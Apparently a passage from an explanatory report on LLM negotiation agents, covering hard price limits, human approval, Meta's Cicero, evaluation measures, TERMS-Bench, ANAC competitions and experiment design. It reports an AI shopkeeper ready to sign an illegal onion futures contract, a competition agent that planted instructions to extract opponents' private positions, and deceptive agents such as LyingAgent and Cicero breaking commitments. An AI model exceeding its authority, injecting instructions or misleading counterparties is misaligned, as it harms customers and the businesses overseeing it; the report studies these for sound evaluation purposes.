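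A confirmation step doesn't help when the mistake favours the customer. Giacomelli would have gladly confirmed $27,162.79. The step also adds one message, which hardly matters at the end of a negotiation but becomes tiresome if the agent settles eight terms separately and confirms each one.

### Limiting what the agent can agree to

A hard limit is a rule in the program that no message can override. Zhang and colleagues set several in TERMS-Bench. Every offer must fall between a lowest and a highest price, and offering or accepting a price worse than the agent's own limit counts as a critical violation. Sellers also may not raise their offers, and buyers may not lower theirs.

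In the car experiment, these rules would have blocked the jump from $42,000 to $43,500. They would also have blocked a deal in which a buyer offered $2,000 now and $100 a month for two years. The model correctly calculated the total as $4,400 and accepted, although its last asking price was $40,000.

The limit has to cover the total value a customer can receive, in whatever form. Seymour Cash reduced discounts while refunds and store credits grew, so a cap on discounts alone would have missed much of the loss.

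Keeping the limit out of the language model's prompt also guards against attempts to extract it. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) reports that one successful entry in MIT's negotiation competition got opposing agents to disclose their private positions by planting instructions in its messages. The freight broker's engine goes further and never reads the carrier's messages.

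An agent loses deals when it handles its limits badly. In the car experiment, people commonly gave up after the model had told them twice that it would go no lower. Its price was often still far above a sensible minimum, so a sale was still possible. An agent near its real limit could offer something else of value, such as an earlier delivery date, but only if the engine includes that option.

Human approval can catch what a fixed limit misses, such as a strange request within the price range. Project Vend's AI shopkeeper was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, and its AI boss supported the plan. A staff member pointed out that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. The shopkeeper also could not pay for purchases itself, so a person always had to be involved.

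The approver needs information that the agent doesn't have. At BMW Toronto, a person was the source of the wrong figure, so asking the same person to approve it might not have helped. Comparing the figure with the dealer's own valuation would have shown that it was about 36% too high. An approval threshold also needs to apply to each customer's combined discounts. If staff review only individual discounts above $50, a customer can get $40 off the table, $40 off the delivery and $40 off the next order, a total of $120, without any review.

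If a person has to approve the agent's offer, the customer has to wait. Car buyers are used to salespeople who have to ask the manager, and an agent can say the same thing if it is true. But at midnight the customer may have to wait until morning, and much of the point of an automated agent is that it answers straight away. BMW Toronto has accepted this delay, and now only its employees present buy-back offers. The CMA asks for less. It wants a person to check regularly that the agent is making the right decisions, which a company can do by reviewing conversations afterwards.

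Companies that negotiate with suppliers have given their agents more freedom. According to PYMNTS, Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI negotiators to make binding supplier deals on a scale no human team could manage. Companies are still working out how much authority the software should have. Such agents are reportedly used for non-critical purchases, which suggests that one answer is to limit what they negotiate about. An agent could then negotiate for office chairs without interruption but have no role in buying aircraft engines.

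## How can one tell whether the language helped?

Suppose a company adds an LLM to its sales agent, and the agent starts closing more deals. The language may have persuaded people, but the LLM may also have changed the offers, or customers may have been keener to buy because the company made the switch just before Christmas. To show that the language helped, a researcher has to keep both the offers and the kind of people the same, which few negotiation experiments do.

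### What Cicero's messages added

Meta's Cicero, an agent that plays the board game Diplomacy, shows how hard it is to tell whether the language helped. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territories called supply centres. Before each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, then all move at once, and they don't have to keep their promises.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, whose design is much like that of a hybrid negotiating agent. A planner predicts what every player will do and picks Cicero's best move. It then gives a language model an "intent", which lists the moves Cicero plans to make and the moves it seeks from its partner. The language model turns the intent into a message, such as "Could you support me into BUL in return?" (BUL is Bulgaria). The planner recalculates the intent after every message Cicero sends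 or receives, so what people write can change its plans.

The language model learned from 40,408 past games between people, with nearly 13 million messages. Bakhtin and colleagues had to label each message with the moves it implied when it was sent. Players lie and change their minds, so the moves they went on to make weren't reliable labels. The researchers instead trained a separate model on exchanges that seemed truthful and used it to estimate the labels.

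Experts then judged messages written for 126 game situations. This is a direct test of whether the text matches the decision.

| What the language model received | Fits the state of the game | Fits Cicero's plan | Notably good message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

Even with the intent, about 7% of Cicero's messages did not fit its plan. If these errors are independent, an agent that sends ten messages has about a 52% chance of sending at least one that does not fit its plan. Cicero therefore filtered its messages before sending them. In a separate test, its contradiction filter caught 65% of contradictions but blocked 24% of all messages.

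Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people who did not know an AI was in their game. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. The whole system played well, but Cicero had a very strong planner, and Bakhtin and colleagues did not enter a version that sent no messages, so the scores don't show what the messages contributed.

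Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested whether messages helped Cicero, an AI that plays Diplomacy. They first ran 180 games among copies of Cicero, in which three copies could send messages and four could not. Depending on the game, the three sent normal messages, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games. Messages about moves did best, earning 0.2 more supply centres than random ones (plausible range −0.5 to 0.9), while starting as France instead of Russia earned 2.8 more.

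Messages made almost no difference when copies of Cicero played each other. People might react more strongly, since someone who receives a nonsensical message may stop cooperating, while a copy of Cicero can still rely on its analysis of the board.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero. They recruited players from Diplomacy forums, paid them at least $70 a game and told them that a bot was taking part. Copies of Cicero won 20 games. They filled 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally good.

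Each turn, people entered their planned moves before talking. Wongkamjan and colleagues counted a message as persuasive if the recipient then made a move that the message had suggested and that was not in their original plan. People persuaded other people in 21.1% of attempts, and Cicero persuaded people in 10.9%. Cicero won despite its lower success rate, so its wins probably came mostly from its moves.

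This still does not prove that Cicero would have done as well without sending messages. A player who never writes to anyone may find no allies, and nobody seems to have tested a silent Cicero against people. Players also got good at spotting the bot and may have resisted its suggestions for that reason.

The persuasion measure would be useful in other negotiations too. A researcher could privately ask a buyer, before the chat and again halfway through, what price they expect to agree on, and see whether the agent's messages changed that expectation.

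### What each measure misses

The studies covered so far use at least six measures of success, and each can make a bad agent look good.

| Measure | What it records | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Deal rate | How many negotiations end in agreement | Deals that are worse for someone than no deal |
| Share of surplus | How the two sides split the gain | A smaller total, or deals that never happened |
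| Joint gain | How much the deal is worth to both sides together | Who got it |
| Subjective value | How the person feels afterwards | Whether the person was misled |
| Honesty | Whether claims match what the agent knows or does | True statements that give a false impression |
| Accuracy of the text | Whether the message matches the engine's decision | Whether the decision was any good |

The deal rate is the easiest measure to collect and probably the most misleading. Suppose an agent offers identical used bicycles to 100 people, and each bicycle is worth $200 to the buyer and $100 to the seller. The company then replaces the agent's fixed phrases with warmer messages and gets the following results.

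| | Fixed phrases | Warmer messages |
|---|---|---|
| Deals | 60 | 70 |
| Price | $160 | $170 |
| Seller's total gain | $3,600 | $4,900 |
| Buyers' total gain | $2,400 | $2,100 |
| Joint gain | $6,000 | $7,000 |

The deal rate and the joint gain both go up, so the company would call the change a success. But the average person who talked to the agent now gains $21 instead of $24, because the 60 people who would have bought a bicycle anyway pay $10 more, while only ten more people buy one and gain $30 each.

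Looking only at completed deals can mislead in the other direction. Suppose the first 60 buyers still pay $160, and the new messages attract ten more buyers to whom a bicycle is worth only $165. The buyers' average gain per deal falls from $40 to $35, although nobody is worse off. A researcher can avoid this by averaging over everyone who started a negotiation and counting each failed negotiation as a gain of zero.

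Vaccaro and colleagues ran a large competition between AI agents. Warm agents got less from each deal, but when there was something to trade, they ended up with more value overall because they reached more deals.

Researchers often measure subjective value with a questionnaire that Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu published in 2006. It has sixteen questions, four on each of four topics. The questions about the outcome include whether the person feels they lost, and those about the self include whether they lost face or went against their own principles. The questions about the process cover whether the other side listened and whether the negotiation was fair. Those about the relationship cover trust and whether the two could deal with each other again.

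A single average over the four parts can hide differences between them. In the jersey dispute, for example, a face clearly changed how students felt about the seller but not how they felt about the terms. Such feelings may also have economic consequences. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) cites one study in which people who felt better after a negotiation got better results in the next one, and another in which pride after a negotiation made the next one go worse.

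However, people's satisfaction with a negotiation doesn't show that they were treated well. LyingAgent's opponents tended to think their lopsided deals were fair. A competition that scored agents only on subjective value might have rewarded LyingAgent for this.

People are also poor judges of honesty. In the Diplomacy games with people, players marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, but only 7.1% of other people's. An automatic comparison of messages with moves suggested instead that Cicero broke a commitment to a person in 0.76% of its messages, while people broke one to each other in 1.5%. Only about half of the broken commitments it flagged were real, but players were no better at spotting lies. They correctly identified just five in the 2,276 messages they received from other people.

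An honest agent could score badly on a questionnaire about honesty simply because people know it is a machine, so the questionnaire measures suspicion. Comparing the agent's messages with the engine's records is a better test of honesty. Suspicion is still worth measuring because it can change how people behave. Players marked about 5% of their own messages to Cicero as lies (273 of roughly 5,150), compared with 2% of their messages to each other (45 of 2,276).

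### Fixing the decision before the words

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes TERMS-Bench, in which a simulated bargainer sets its price separately from its tone. In the first of two steps in each turn, a program decides whether the bargainer accepts the agent's offer, walks away or names a new price. The new price closes part of the gap between the bargainer's last price and its limit. For example, a seller that last asked for $150, has a limit of $100 and is set to close a fifth of the gap would ask for $140, plus or minus a small random amount.

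The program draws a mood (positive, neutral or negative) and a posture (conceding, holding or pressing) only after that. GPT-5.2 then writes a message that matches both.

The bargainer comes in six types. In four of them, its prices depend mainly on either its own limit and urgency or the agent's behavior, and its messages either reveal how tough it really is or give little sign of it. The other two types are erratic and hostile. Because the researchers know the bargainer's limit and the rules in every negotiation, they can calculate how well an ideal player would do and compare the agent with that.

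Thirteen LLM agents each played the same 1,800 negotiations. All but the weakest closed at least 95% of the possible deals, so the deal rate hardly distinguished the agents, but their gains did. Claude Opus 4.6 won 69% of the available surplus and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro won 52%, although Doubao closed slightly more deals (99.9% against 99.3%). In a third of the negotiations no price suited both sides, and almost every agent correctly left without a deal.

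All thirteen agents won less surplus when the bargainer's messages revealed its real stance than when they revealed little. The loss ranged from 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points and was statistically significant for nine models. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages led the agents to concede too much and that pressure disrupted their bargaining. The loss shrank for all eleven models they retested with real Amazon products, so it may be partly due to the use of abstract tasks, in which an agent has little information besides the messages.

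TERMS-Bench tests only how an agent responds to words. The bargainer it faces decides whether to accept an offer based on the price, the time left, its own urgency and how the agent has been conceding. That formula does not include anything the agent writes, so the agent gets no credit for good arguments.

A researcher can test a communication layer by having two groups of people negotiate with the same engine and varying only how its offers are worded. This is possible because the engine commits to a price before a separate step puts it into words. Any difference between the groups then comes from the wording.

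### Competitions with people

The Human-Agent Negotiation League does show people the agents' messages. It is part of ANAC, the yearly competition whose 2017 to 2022 version LyingAgent entered, and 2026 was the new league's first full edition. According to ANAC's *Call for Submissions*, the agent and the person take turns making offers, and both can write freely alongside them. Teams could program an agent from scratch, rewrite the prompts of an LLM, or combine ready-made parts for making offers, accepting them and modelling the opponent.

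ANAC's *Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) reports that 24 teams registered and 19 agents ran in the official competition. The agents first negotiated with LLMs that played people with different personalities, and the best then negotiated with people recruited online. ANAC ranked agents by the points they earned and also gave people questionnaires about them. In August the organisers announced winners for both individual advantage and people's ratings. Having two awards makes sense, because an agent can win on points by bullying people.

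The league can't show how much the text contributed, because each team designed its offers and its messages together. But an agent returns its decision and its text separately, and ANAC publishes every submitted agent after the competition, so researchers could rerun the finalists without their text and see how much worse they do with people. The difference might be large for an agent that gives its reasons in its text but makes firm offers.

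The rankings also depend heavily on luck. ANAC's *Tournament 19180 Results* lists automated practice runs, presumably against simulated people, in which each agent negotiated 24 times. In one run, the agent hagent came first out of 23 with an average of 5,810 points. In a later run, the same version came 19th out of 24 with an average of 4,150.

That swing is expected with so few negotiations. Scores ran from 0 to 10,000 and typically varied by about 4,100 points from one negotiation to the next, so an average over 24 negotiations is uncertain by about 4,100/√24, or 840 points. The difference between two such averages is uncertain by about 1,190 points, and a gap of 1,660 can easily arise by chance. In the later run, only about 1,010 points separated the first agent from the thirteenth.

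How organisers score the people also affects the results. In ANAC's *HAN 2025 Pilot* (2025), 27 visitors to a conference in Montreal negotiated with AI agents 1,452 times for a share of $1,000. Only 40% to 49% of the negotiations ended in agreement, depending on the scenario, compared with more than 90% for the students in *PieArena*. One reason may be that anyone who played a scenario more than four times kept only their best three scores, so they could risk making extreme demands and walk away without losing anything.

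The pilot's 1,452 negotiations provide far less evidence than 1,452 independent ones would, because four people played nearly half of them and results from one person tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between one person's results is only 0.1, 27 people who play 54 times each provide about as much information as 230 people who play once.

The 2026 rules keep some of this. Another version of ANAC's *Call for Submissions* offers prizes for the best human negotiators and counts only their best sessions, so they can practise without penalty. The new interface also shows them how their score changes with each offer, to encourage rational choices. These measures give the agents serious opponents, but customers rarely get to practise or see a graph of their own interests.

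The GLEE (Games in Language-based Economic Environments, 2026) competition covers more kinds of talk. In August 2026, agents and people competed in bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games for $6,000 in prizes. The organisers also entered their own LLMs as unranked references.

A shared ranking allows agents and people to be compared in the same games. But, as in the league, players differ in both strategy and way of talking, so their ranks don't show whether the language helped. GLEE also ranks each account by its best agent, which favours people who enter several. If someone enters ten equally good agents, the highest-rated one will on average be overrated by about one and a half times the standard error of a single agent's rating.

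### Simulated people and real ones

Testing whether the language helped would be much easier if researchers could replace the people with language models. Vaccaro and Curhan make the best case for this with a method called personality engineering, in which researchers set an agent's warmth and dominance on numerical scales, for example 50 out of 100 on both, and run thousands of negotiations at different settings. Negotiation textbooks advise people to be warm and assertive at once, but few people can do this for long, and people who receive the same instruction interpret it differently. An agent does not get tired or carry resentment from one negotiation into the next.

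Their paper proposes a method and has no new data. They admit that a step from 60 to 70 in warmth may not equal a step from 70 to 80, and that results may depend on the model. A personality prompt can also change an agent's decisions, as it did for the angry buyers in *Deal Me Maybe*, so an experiment to isolate the effect of warm words needs an engine that fixes the offers.

Researchers have compared simulated negotiators with human ones, and the simulated ones have been wrong in both directions.

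The models in the house sale and the chip-trading game gave more away than people did. In supply chain experiments by Kirshner and colleagues, summarised by Vaccaro and Curhan, LLM agents bargained much as people do but were more likely to reach a deal. So simulated people often seem too agreeable, which would make almost any agent tested on them look better than it would with real people.

In the Diplomacy games, by contrast, people's attempts to persuade Cicero succeeded only 8.6% of the time, less than half as often as their attempts to persuade each other. A persuasive agent would therefore look worse against copies of Cicero than against people. Correcting for such errors requires knowing their size, which can only be measured in tests with people.

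Vaccaro and Curhan suggest combining a large simulated sample with a small human one. Suppose an agent closes 90% of 10,000 negotiations with simulated customers. The researchers also recruit 200 people and simulate each one individually. The simulations predict that 85% of these people will agree, but only 70% do. The simulations overestimate agreement by 15 points, so the corrected estimate for the large sample is 75%.

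This saves money only if the simulations predict which individuals will agree. Suppose they get the overall rate roughly right but are no better than chance about each person. The uncertainty in the correction alone is then about 4.1 points, compared with 3.2 from using only the 200 people. The simulations would make the estimate worse unless the researchers gave them less weight.

Simulated people are therefore useful for finding faults in an agent, such as offers below its limit, and for discarding hopeless designs. Discarding designs this way is risky, however, when the designer is choosing between ways of talking. The 2026 league used LLMs to select the agents that would negotiate with people, so it may have excluded agents that did badly with LLMs but that people would have liked.

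### The experiment that is missing

The phone-plan experiment compared a selling agent with and without an LLM, so it varied the wording but not the strategy. A fuller experiment would pair each of two kinds of wording with each of two strategies. Suppose the agent sells a bicycle, opens at $200 and may go down to $150 over ten rounds. It follows a concession curve like the freight broker's, and the two strategies are two shapes of that curve.

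| Strategy | Price in round 5 | Fixed phrases | LLM wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds firm until late | $191 | Group A | Group B |
| Concedes early | $160 | Group C | Group D |

Groups A and B receive the same price in every round, and so do groups C and D, because the price curve depends only on the round, as in OG-Narrator. If the engine also reacted to bids, friendly messages might lead someone to bid more, and the engine would change its offers in response. That would be a real effect of the words, but hard to separate from the effect of the prices.

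Two strategies are necessary because the wording might help only one of them. A firm agent has to explain why it won't move, and a good explanation could keep people from leaving. An agent that concedes early may not need one.

Everything else should be the same for all four groups. People should be able to type freely, with the same model reading their messages, so that the experiment tests only the writing half of the communication layer. The agent should take equally long to reply in every group and tell everyone that it is a machine. Because an LLM can answer questions such as "Does it come with a lock?", the fixed-phrase agent should have prepared answers to common questions. Otherwise, the experiment will partly measure who got more information. The fixed phrases should also be well written.

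The researchers would tell each buyer privately what the bicycle is worth to them and pay a bonus that depends on the price. For some buyers, the value should be below $150, so that no sensible deal exists. If LLM wording produces more deals with those buyers, it is leading people to accept losses. Before they start, the researchers should commit to each buyer's gain as the main result, with failed negotiations counted as zero. They should also report the seller's gain, the deal rate, the four parts of subjective value, and how often a message contradicted the engine.

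Such an experiment needs more people than most of those described so far. Suppose that the deal rate with fixed phrases is 60% and the researchers want to detect a rise to 70%. They accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there, and want an 80% chance of finding one that is. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)²

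Detecting a difference of 0.1 between conditions takes about 350 people per condition, given a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists. This number comes from (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.45 / 0.1², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk, 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance, and 0.45 measures how much individual results vary.

How many people the whole experiment needs depends on the question.

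| Question | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Does LLM wording help on average over both strategies? | 175 | 700 |
| Does it help with each strategy separately? | 350 | 1,400 |
| Does it help more with one strategy than the other? | 730 | 2,900 |

The last row assumes that LLM wording adds ten points with one strategy and nothing with the other. This case needs the most participants because the researchers have to compare two differences, each with its own uncertainty.

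Smaller effects soon become impractical to detect in a laboratory. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a rise of 5 points instead of 10 takes about four times as many people. Detecting an overall rise like the one on eBay, 0.4 points from a base of about 44%, would take roughly 240,000 negotiations in each group, and only a large marketplace has that many.

Effects on feelings are easier to detect than effects on deals. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation in subjective value, about what the animated figure caused in the jersey dispute, takes only 63 people per group. That may be one reason small studies often find that an agent's manner changes how people feel but rarely find that it changes the deal. If a study with 150 people finds no effect on deals, that is weak evidence that there is none.

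### When the model changes during the study

Recruiting 1,400 people can take weeks, and the company that runs the language model may update it in the meantime. Suppose 60% of negotiations end in a deal when the agent uses fixed phrases. With an LLM, 70% do before an update halfway through the study, and 60% do after it. Researchers who don't notice the update will report 65% for the LLM, a rate that neither version had.

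A model update during the study does more damage if researchers test the groups one after another. If the first LLM groups finish before the update and a friendlier LLM condition starts after it, researchers can't separate the effect of friendliness from the effect of the update. Assigning people to all conditions at random throughout the study spreads the effect of a change evenly. The fixed phrases never change, so a shift in the results of the group that receives them must come from the people or the season.

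Researchers can reduce the risk of the model changing during an experiment by using a dated version that the provider promises not to alter, or an open model that they run themselves. They can also send the agent the same fifty test messages every morning and compare its replies with the previous day's. Replies vary a little even when the model stays the same, so researchers need to know the normal variation before they can recognise a real change. An open model also lets other people repeat the experiment years later, when a commercial model may no longer be available.

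Fixing the model version solves the problem only within one study. Vaccaro and Curhan call for repeating experiments with different models and prompts, because a personality that one model expresses clearly may come across differently in another. The bicycle sale study could run groups B and D with two LLMs from different companies. This would add about 700 people if the effect has to be measured separately for each strategy, but it would show whether the result comes from LLM wording in general or from one product.

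Companies have the same difficulty after they deploy an agent, because customers in March and September may be talking to different models under the same name. A company could keep a small, randomly chosen share of its customers on fixed phrases. If the gap in results between them and the other customers changes after an update, the company will know that the model caused the change, not the season or the prices.
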